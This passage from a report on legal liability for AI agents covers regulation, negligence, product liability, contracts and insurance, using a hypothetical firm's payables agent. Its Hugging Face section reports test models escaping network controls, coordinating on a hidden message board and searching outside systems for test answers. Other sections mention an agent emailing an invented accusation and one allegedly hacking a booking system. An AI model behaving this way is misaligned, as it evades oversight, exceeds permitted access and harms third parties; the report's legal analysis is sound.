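The AEPD also recommends a "rule of 2", which the law firm Freshfields describes as never letting an agent combine three risk factors without human involvement. Meta's 2025 version lists these factors as reading untrusted input, having access to sensitive data or systems, and being able to change things or communicate with outsiders. Northmoor's payables agent combines all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, can see their bank details and schedules payments.

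Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them obtain human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions and warns against defining an agent's purposes so broadly that almost any use of data would fit.

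### UK regulators and the search for someone in control

British financial firms must achieve outcomes that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets, such as treating customers fairly. Their senior managers are also personally responsible, and the FCA can penalise them. Reed and colleagues infer from the FCA's earlier papers that it would be unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence. But the Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, leaves the question to later reform.

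The auditing standard ISA (UK) 220, issued by the Financial Reporting Council, similarly requires one partner to take overall responsibility for the quality of each audit. It also includes a warning to auditors about automation bias. If Northmoor's auditors used an agent to test its payments, that partner would still be responsible for the work.

These rules make it easy to identify a responsible person, but that person may be unable to fix the problem. Suppose a lender's agent refuses loans overnight because a supplier changed one of its data tools. The lender didn't know about the change, the supplier doesn't know how the lender uses the tool, and the model's developer has heard of neither. The FCA can punish the lender, but that won't repair the tool. The Mills Review warns that regulators may be unable to "identify a de facto responsible party". Reed and colleagues argue that rules which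 bind only the user of an AI system make that user answer for risks it can neither understand nor control.

They would therefore bring suppliers within the regulator's reach too. One way is through contracts, as the FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to obtain information from the supplier and access to its data and premises. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, which gives the financial regulators some authority over it. This could apply to a major model developer but probably not to a small firm like Tallyworks. Microsoft funded the research, although these proposals would probably mean more regulation for companies like Microsoft.

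Firms, like individual owners, can have reasons not to monitor their agents closely. Reed and colleagues point out that monitoring creates evidence that the firm knew about a fault, and that the same evidence can show a breach of several laws at once. Regulators can make ignorance less attractive by being more lenient with firms that report their own failures. The ICO already tells organisations it will take self-reporting into account.

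### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so. It has four parts:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** Choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's tools and data before it starts work.
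2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** Divide responsibilities among the people and companies involved, and set checkpoints where a person must approve important actions.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** Test the agent before deployment, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** Tell users what the agent can do, and train staff who work with it.

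Northmoor could adopt most of this with little change to the limits, escalation rules and reviews described earlier. The fourth part suits a trigger-driven agent least, because the person who most needs the information may be a supplier or a job applicant who never chose to use the agent.

### Should regulators prescribe approval steps?

Singapore only recommends checkpoints. A regulator could go further and specify when a person must approve an agent's action.

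Such a rule would be easy to enforce because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a regulator can verify that a company carried out a required step without judging how well it did so. The rule would also apply before harm occurs, which matters when compensation cannot undo the harm, as with a wrongful arrest. And it would protect careful companies from competitors that save money by dropping human review.

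In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It said regulators should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. In a later Anthropic test, paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which supports this objection. Reed and colleagues have a related worry that detailed process rules can turn compliance into box-ticking.

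Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers can run them with fewer interruptions. Its standard is also hard to apply to a run at 2:40 a.m., since a company could claim that Priya Nair was in a position to intervene just because she could have opened the log.

The objection is strongest against a rule that covers every action, but neither the AI Act nor Singapore's framework contains such a rule. It is weaker against a rule that covers only a short list of actions, such as rejecting a job applicant or sending money that nobody can recover.

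Regulators could also set a standard for results. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation, much as British law requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Northmoor could check its invoice agent against this standard by comparing the agent's wrongful closures with its clerks' past mistakes. Recruitment has no agreed measure of a good decision, so a regulator would probably have to rely on human approval.

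In that case it should require evidence that the approval works. The Irish workshop could record how many rejections its manager reviews each day, how long she spends on each, and how many planted mistakes she catches. These figures would also help show whether she makes the decision herself, as Article 22 requires, or only confirms the agent's choice.

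## Who is liable under existing law

Regulators can make harm less likely, but an injured party who wants compensation has to find someone who owes it. Liability falls on the people and companies that build, sell or deploy the AI system, because the system itself is not a legal person and cannot own money, owe a debt or be a defendant.

Sometimes the answer is simple. Northmoor's agent closed a valid invoice in June, but Northmoor had ordered the 40 boards and received them, so it owes Eskdale £8,400 whatever its software did. Eskdale does not have to prove that anyone was careless. British law also adds interest to late payments between businesses, normally at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. If the base rate were 4% and Northmoor paid 60 days late, Eskdale could claim

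interest = £8,400 × 0.12 × 60/365 ≈ £166

plus a fixed £70 for a debt of this size. The law gets harder when the injured party has no contract to rely on, or when several companies contributed to the harm.

### Why a software agent is not an agent in law

In the older, legal sense of the word, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. If Northmoor sends a buyer to a timber auction, he can commit Northmoor to a purchase. He also owes Northmoor loyalty, and he may have to compensate the seller if he bids without authority. Software cannot agree to these duties or pay compensation for breaching them. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

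If Northmoor's stock agent orders 60 boards at 2:40 a.m., the order counts as Northmoor's own and can bind the company, much as a signed form would. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. English courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. Eskdale cannot see Northmoor's internal limits, so an order for £16,800 would probably bind Northmoor even if Priya Nair had told the agent to stop at £10,000.

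An order for 8,000 boards would be different, because Eskdale would realise it was a mistake. English law does not let a seller take advantage of an offer it knows is a mistake. But if Eskdale's sales agent accepted the order a second later, nobody at Eskdale would have known about the mistake.

Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had led to automated trades in which the trading firm B2C2 sold at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Because a program has no knowledge, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known and believed. They found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and ruled for B2C2. The programs in that case followed fixed rules, but a language model can accept an order that no programmer considered, so the ruling gives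 less guidance about whose knowledge would count.

### Negligence without a negligent machine

Where no contract covers the harm, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a foreseeable loss. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English private law applies to harm that nobody intended AI to cause. The statement does not bind the courts, but so few cases exist that judges will probably consult it. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that the taskforce consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement does not cover the formation of contracts by AI.

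Suppose Northmoor dries timber in a kiln, and an agent starts a heating run whenever a sensor detects damp wood. One night the agent overheats the kiln and starts a fire that spreads to a neighbour's house.

If a night watchman had carelessly caused the fire, Northmoor would have to pay for his mistake even if it had hired and trained him well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It does not cover software because, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. The neighbour's claim is therefore harder to prove when an agent replaces the watchman, because she has to find a human mistake elsewhere, such as Northmoor ignoring an earlier alarm or the developer selling the agent without a temperature limit.

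Vicarious liability still applies when an employee uses AI carelessly. If a Northmoor technician had typed the wrong temperature into the agent's settings, the neighbour could claim against Northmoor for the technician's mistake.

### Which companies owe a duty

Under the UK statement, careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the statement's example of a tool that reads medical scans. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. A company that makes a general-purpose model usually cannot foresee each use, so the taskforce thinks it is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that are unforeseeable or poorly tested.

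On this view the kiln agent's developer is an obvious defendant, since it knew exactly what customers would use the agent for. Tallyworks is in a similar position with its accounts-payable agent, except that Eskdale's loss, overdraft interest, is purely financial. English negligence law readily compensates injury and property damage, but it compensates purely financial loss only if the defendant took on some responsibility to the person who lost money. Eskdale has never dealt with Tallyworks, so its claim would probably fail even if it could prove that Tallyworks had designed the notes badly.

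The taskforce suggests that a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to penalise careful developers, but A&O Shearman replies that withholding updates is also risky, because people are then more likely to suffer harm, and a court that found a duty anyway could treat the missing update as a breach.

A company keeps a few duties even when it hands the work to someone else, such as an employer's duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to protect its patients. According to *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool cannot avoid liability to a patient by blaming the tool's developer. The trust has to pay the patient, and can then seek a contribution from the developer. If the kiln fire burned one of Northmoor's own workers, the worker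 could probably rely on such a duty, but the neighbour could not.

The law is less clear if the developer was careful too. In the established cases, the company is liable for a contractor's negligence. Mishcon de Reya describes a broader rule for AI, under which the company is likely to be liable whenever the AI causes the harm that the company had a duty to prevent. If courts accept the broader rule, an injured worker would be in a much better position than a neighbour whose house burned in the same fire.

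### How much supervision counts as reasonable care

The taskforce expects professionals to check that an AI system suits the task, understand it well enough, and oversee its outputs. Failing to oversee the outputs is likely to be negligent. In some cases, failing to use AI at all is also likely to be negligent, for instance if a radiologist misses a cancer that a widely used system would have detected. These expectations do not specify how often someone at a company should check an agent that runs at night.

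American law has a famous test for that, from a case about an absent watchman. In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York Harbor was moving barges when one of them, the *Anna C*, broke loose. It struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if a precaution costs less than the loss it should prevent:

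B < P × L

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss and *L* its size. For a precaution that reduces the risk without removing it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose supervision of an agent costs $200 a month and cuts the monthly chance of a $100,000 loss from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

(0.02 − 0.005) × $100,000 = $1,500 a month

Since $1,500 is far more than $200, a company that omitted the supervision would look negligent.

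The result depends on the supervisor's success at catching mistakes. In this example she prevents three-quarters of the losses. Anthropic's paid testers did much worse with dangerous commands:

| Share of losses that supervision prevents | Expected monthly saving | Worth $200 a month? |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1,500 | Yes |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | $272 | Barely |
| 5%, the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts | $100 | No |

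The testers' rates may not apply to other work, but a company could use figures like these to argue that reasonable care did not require a person to approve every action. The injured party could reply that the company should have taken a better precaution, such as a spending cap, which costs almost nothing.

Courts rarely calculate care this way. Judges usually instruct juries only to decide whether the defendant acted with the ordinary care of a reasonable person, and English judges weigh the risk against the cost of precautions without a formula. A company also seldom knows *P* before something goes wrong. But the formula shows that *L* must include other people's losses. If Northmoor counted only its own money, it would have little reason to check for closed invoices.

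Hand's ruling was also narrower than the formula suggests. The court made the barge's owner bear part of the loss because a bargee should have been aboard during "the working hours of daylight". It did not decide whether a bargee had to be there at night.

### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. With an AI system, this may require evidence of what the system would have done under different instructions. The taskforce thinks experts could test this by running simulations with other inputs or safeguards. A&O Shearman explains that if the defendant kept no proper record, a court could draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Deleting logs may therefore weaken a company's defence.

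The test also fails when several parties contribute to one harm. Suppose three factories each carelessly release 40 kilograms of waste into a river that can safely absorb 70. No factory releases enough to do the damage alone, but any two release 80 kilograms, which is still too much. Each could therefore truthfully claim that its own carelessness made no difference. English law sometimes avoids this result by asking whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage. The taskforce uses a similar example, in which an AI system runs one of the factories, and sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases. The rule could help someone harmed by a chain of agents, but only if she can also prove that the companies behind those agents were careless.

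A claimant's own mistakes can reduce her damages, but this defence, contributory negligence, never removes liability completely. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two examples from the statement, a user who ignores the supplier's warnings and one who fails "to intervene when errors first emerged". The defence does not apply to a debt, so Northmoor could not pay less than £8,400 on the grounds that Eskdale waited until August to phone.

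### When the AI acts by itself

The taskforce concludes that the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A developer might argue that an agent's own choice, like a stranger's crime, breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that autonomous acts resemble human decisions, but treating them as a break in the chain could leave nobody legally responsible. The taskforce treats misuse by a bad actor differently. A knife maker is generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone, and an AI developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented it.

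Invoice fraud falls partly into both categories. If an agent pays a criminal's account because of a false invoice footer, a bad actor has misused the agent, and the agent has also acted without anyone's approval. But fake invoices are so common that the developer of a payments product would struggle to argue that the fraud was unforeseeable.

Lawyers also read the statement differently on highly autonomous systems. Pinsent Masons concludes that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. But A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's concern that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable unless the law develops. Both views can be right, because a court may want to hold someone responsible for an agent that acts alone but be unable to identify what the developer did carelessly. That difficulty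 is most likely to arise under the exception for unforeseeable acts.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, used an improvised message board to share what they learned, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

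Whether the intrusion was foreseeable depends partly on how a court describes it. OpenAI could say that hundreds of agents, meant to work separately, had cooperated to exploit flaws that nobody knew about. The intrusion was probably unforeseeable if described in that much detail, but English law does not usually require a defendant to foresee the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so it did not matter that the explosion was not. If a court describes the intrusion more broadly, as getting past the test's controls and entering someone else's system, OpenAI has a much weaker case.

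What OpenAI knew changed over time:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach those who later led the July response |
| 4–5 July | Agents had caused an outage in an internal service | The security team closed a known route, rebuilt the service and allowed the tests to resume |
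| 10–12 July | No one had yet connected the agents to Hugging Face | The agents entered its systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to the intrusion | OpenAI stopped test runs and notified Hugging Face |

In early May, OpenAI could have argued that it had isolated the models and had no sign that they would escape. That argument was much weaker by the time the tests resumed in July. Arguing that the people who restarted the tests had not heard what happened in May would not help OpenAI much, because negligence also covers what a reasonable company in its position would have found out. On these facts, the exception probably would not protect OpenAI under English law.

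OpenAI's best argument that the incident was unforeseeable is that earlier models had mostly cheated in simpler ways, such as looking up answers on public websites. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can now do. Even if a court accepted this argument for July 2026, the next developer would find it harder to make because the incident is now public. The same applies to small failures, so once Northmoor's agent has wrongly closed one invoice, neither Northmoor nor Tallyworks can call a second wrongful closure unforeseeable.

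### What California's AB 316 rules out

The lawsuits over the intrusion are in California and do not rest on English negligence law. A state law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. The law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. LASST was not the victim of the intrusion, so it also has to show that it was itself injured. It cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. It is asking for court orders restricting OpenAI, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely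 without merit".

AB 316 does little by itself here because the claim requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". The law prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI had the required knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. Some of the agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, but an agent's reasoning is not the same as an employee's knowledge, and AB 316 does not change that.

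California's attorney general filed a separate suit on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of money that people and organisations lost. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

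Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. Instead of arguing that "the AI did it by itself", a company could claim that no reasonable person could have foreseen what the AI did. The law creates no new duty and does not divide a loss between developer and deployer. If Northmoor used its agent in California, Northmoor and Tallyworks could still blame each other, but neither could use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

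### Strict liability for software in the EU

EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring proof of carelessness. It counts software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, though a substantial change after that date can make a product count as new.

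Suppose the kiln stood at Northmoor's Irish workshop and the agent's developer first sold the agent in 2027. The neighbour could claim from the developer if the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. She would not have to show who had made a mistake or why. She could also claim from the model's developer if the model was a defective part of the product. Northmoor would become liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent outside the developer's control.

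A neighbour cannot easily prove what happened inside a kiln agent. Under the directive, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer fails to comply, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it malfunctioned obviously in normal use.

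The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. A software developer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a security update, while the developer still controlled the software. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a developer whose agent builds up notes over time can expect a court to examine how those notes affected safety. Unless national law excludes the defence, the developer can still escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

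The directive would not help Eskdale, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The neighbour could claim for her house, but the directive excludes property and data used only for work, such as the machines of a factory owner next door. Most of the harm from agents that pay invoices, move money or answer customers is financial, so the directive does not cover it.

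Britain's equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is narrower still. Whittaker notes that it applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. An agent built into the kiln might be covered, but one that controlled it from the cloud probably would not. The Law Commission plans to review how the Act treats software.

### Cases about answers

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistakes, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot's answer to a customer's question. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction after booking, within 90 days. Another page on the site correctly stated that this was not allowed, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken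 reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The ruling does not bind other courts. Moffatt also read the chatbot's answer and decided for himself to buy the tickets, whereas no person makes such a decision before an agent sends a payment at 2:40 a.m. A 2026 German ruling on the AI summaries above Google's search results also concerned answers rather than actions.

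These cases still matter for trigger-driven agents because many of these agents send messages. Slaughter and May reports the UK taskforce's view that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking for it. The same reasoning should apply to an email from Northmoor's agent telling Eskdale that it need not chase a duplicate invoice. If Eskdale lost money by relying on that email, it would look for carelessness in how Northmoor or its supplier had designed, tested or deployed the agent. It would not have to prove that anyone at Northmoor had read the email.

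An agent's messages can also damage reputations. One of the laboratory agents in *Agents of Chaos* emailed an invented accusation to everyone on its contact list. Under the UK statement, liability for defamation depends on who participated in or authorised the publication. Mishcon de Reya notes that a company is more likely to count as a publisher if it reviews the output by hand or uses AI to publish statements to the public as part of its business. Checking an agent's emails could therefore make a company easier to sue, although it would also give the company more chances to stop a false accusation.

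### Dividing one wrong payment

In October, Northmoor overpaid Eskdale by £2,100 for boards that never arrived. Daniel Hart had approved the invoice on a screen that no longer showed the delivery count, because version 3.2 of Tallyworks' instructions had removed it.

Eskdale has to repay the money unless the two firms agree that it will deliver the missing boards instead. English law lets someone who pays by mistake recover the money even if he was careless, so Hart's approval does not help Eskdale. If Eskdale repays in full, the other parties have little left to dispute.

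Suppose Eskdale goes bankrupt before anyone notices, and Northmoor recovers nothing from it. The loss stays with Northmoor unless it can claim against Tallyworks. Northmoor would have to show that Tallyworks carelessly removed the delivery count and that Hart would have refused the invoice if he had seen the count. September's approval requests, which included the count, would be useful evidence. The claim would probably rest on Northmoor's contract with Tallyworks, which may limit what Tallyworks owes.

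Tallyworks could argue that Northmoor was also at fault, for example, if Tallyworks had announced the change and told customers to test it, but Nair had not done so. If a court could reduce the damages for this reason and put Northmoor's share of the blame at a quarter, Tallyworks would pay £2,100 × 0.75 = £1,575.

| Party | Bears, if Eskdale repays | Bears, if Eskdale cannot repay |
|---|---|---|
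| Eskdale, the supplier | £2,100 | £0 |
| Tallyworks, the developer | £0 | £1,575 |
| Northmoor, the deployer | £0 | £525 |
| Nair, the named owner | £0 | £0 |

The figures are illustrative, and a court might divide the loss quite differently. They omit the company that made the underlying model because the model followed the instructions Tallyworks had written, and nothing suggests that it failed.

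Nair and Hart would probably pay nothing. In principle, an English employer can recover a loss from an employee whose carelessness caused it, but employers rarely try. In a claim against Tallyworks, a court would treat Nair and Hart's mistakes as Northmoor's. Nair may still have to explain to her finance director why nobody tested the update.

In England, a dispute over £1,575 would normally go through the small claims procedure, in which the winner usually cannot recover lawyers' fees. Even if Northmoor won, it might spend more on proving what version 3.2 did than it would get back.

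## Contracts, insurance and proposals for new liability rules

Northmoor's claim against Tallyworks over the October overpayment would depend largely on their contract. A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way companies in an AI supply chain divide losses. Four kinds of terms matter most. A warranty is a promise about the product, and a disclaimer withdraws promises that the law might otherwise imply. A cap limits what one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's loss from a particular cause, such as a lawsuit by an outsider.

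### What two vendors promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement divide losses in similar ways. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add rules for agents.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the vendor owes | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The customer's payments for the previous 12 months, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
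| Warranty | None that outputs are accurate; the service comes "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Vendor's indemnity to the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity to the vendor | Claims over the customer's data or forbidden uses | Claims over the customer's content, its applications or forbidden uses |
| Supervision | The customer decides where a person should review outputs | The customer provides oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences |

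Anthropic's liability cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the loss. Both vendors also generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Their indemnities would help if an agent's output infringed someone's copyright, but not if the agent paid the wrong supplier.

OpenAI makes the customer responsible for an agent's actions, including any purchases and payments. The customer must set limits, review what the agent does and monitor its accounts. OpenAI does not specify how often to review or monitor, so a company that reads a sample of runs each week could argue that it has done enough, which would be much harder for a company that never reviewed any.

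These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. Eskdale never accepted a cap, so the cap would not reduce any claim Eskdale had against a model's developer. For a purely financial loss, however, Eskdale would probably have no claim.

### The squeezed middle

A company that builds on someone else's model can owe its customers more than it can recover from its supplier. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle".

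Suppose Tallyworks pays its model supplier £30,000 a year. To win Northmoor's business, it promises to reimburse any money that the agent sends to the wrong account, up to £250,000. A fault in the model then sends £200,000 to the wrong accounts, and nobody can get it back. If the supplier's cap is one year's fees, Tallyworks bears at least

£200,000 − £30,000 = £170,000

Tallyworks could easily bear more of the loss. The supplier has not promised that the model is accurate, and could argue that money Tallyworks owes its customers is an indirect loss. If the same fault hit five customers equally, Tallyworks would owe £1,000,000 and could still recover no more than £30,000. That might bankrupt Tallyworks, and its promise to Northmoor would then be worth very little.

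Tallyworks could cap what it owes Northmoor at a year's fees, say £12,000. Northmoor would then bear £188,000 of the £200,000. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms, but Northmoor would have to go to court to find out whether this cap is enforceable.

Model suppliers can also pass losses on to their customers. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer that builds an application must defend OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to it and cover any damages, with no cap. If Eskdale sued OpenAI over an agent that Tallyworks had built on its model, Tallyworks could have to pay OpenAI's losses as well as its own.

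### What ordinary insurance now leaves out

Tallyworks could insure against the £170,000, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of these, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to the part of a policy that insures a company's products and completed work, and removes cover there for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any system that learned from data and can create content or responses, including text and code.

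An agent built on a language model seems to fit that definition. If a kiln agent started a fire in the United States, a developer whose policy included the form would probably have no cover for damage to the neighbour's house. A companion form applies the exclusion to general liability cover, which would affect the business running the kiln. A third form excludes only "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

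The three forms change little when an agent pays the wrong account, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses. Tallyworks would rely on errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical work. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion applies to claims over the use or development of AI and over a company's policies and procedures for AI. A policy with this exclusion might therefore not cover a claim that Northmoor had supervised its agent badly.

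Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge more for AI risks instead, because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. Older policies that do not mention AI may cover AI-related losses by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance could also pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

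The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an insurance policy that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI. Read literally, this could exclude a dispute over faulty furniture because an agent wrote the delivery email. The firm advises customers to negotiate such wording before they sign.

### What specialist insurers cover and ask to see

Other insurers sell policies that name AI failures. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes Armilla as a Canadian AI liability specialist that writes policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists cover for claims over an agent's incorrect decisions and failures to escalate. The closed Eskdale invoice fits that description because the agent should have sent it to a clerk.

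Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026. It tells buyers to ask whether their E&O policy excludes indemnities they have promised to customers. Armilla profits when buyers find such gaps, but Tallyworks should still ask, because an ordinary policy might not cover its promise to reimburse Northmoor.

Specialist insurers want evidence about the system before or while they insure it. Every policy from Armilla includes an independent certification of the AI system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup whose launch Fortune (2025) covered, combines insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. A summary of the standard from AIUC includes these requirements:

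- human review of outputs that the system has flagged
- formal approval processes and plans for handling AI failures
- checks on suppliers
- tests for invented facts and unauthorised tool calls

Auditors repeat the technical tests at least every quarter, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles startups. Safer systems get better terms, and companies with riskier ones must fix the problems before they can buy cover. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) gives similar advice to buyers of cyber insurance. Its list of controls begins with human oversight, followed by control of who and what can access the company's systems.

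*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that linking premiums to such evidence would push businesses towards safer practice. This would work only if the evidence predicts losses. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through an approval gate, so an auditor who checks only that a gate exists learns little about the risk. An insurer would learn more from how many planted invoices Northmoor's reviewers caught, or from proof that the payment system enforces a daily cap.

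### How the proposals compare

Contracts and voluntary insurance offer little to an outsider whose loss no policy covers. Suppose the kiln fire destroys a neighbour's house worth £300,000, although both Northmoor and the agent's developer took reasonable care. Under English negligence law, she or her home insurer would probably bear the loss. Several proposals would change that:

| Rule | Who pays | What the neighbour must prove | What it encourages |
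|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, as now | Whoever was careless, so here nobody | Carelessness, and that it caused the fire | Precautions that a court would expect |
| Strict liability | The developer, the deployer or both | That the agent caused the fire | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents |
| Automated-vehicle model | An insurer first, then whoever had control | That the agent caused the fire while acting by itself | Safer design of highly autonomous agents |
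| Dog law | The owner, if there is one | Depends on the rules for that class of system | Closer control of risky systems |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Whatever the liability rule requires | Safety measures that lower the premium |
| Staked funds | A deposit made in advance | Whatever releases the deposit | Avoiding the loss of the deposit |
| Limited personhood | The agent's own assets | A valid claim against the agent | Depends on who loses those assets |

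### Strict liability or fault

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Under a fault rule, the person who lost her place would have to show, for example, that the developer had tested the agent badly or that the user had been careless. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the agent removed her from the class. Her loss may have been no more than the price of a class, so she would be unlikely to sue under either rule.

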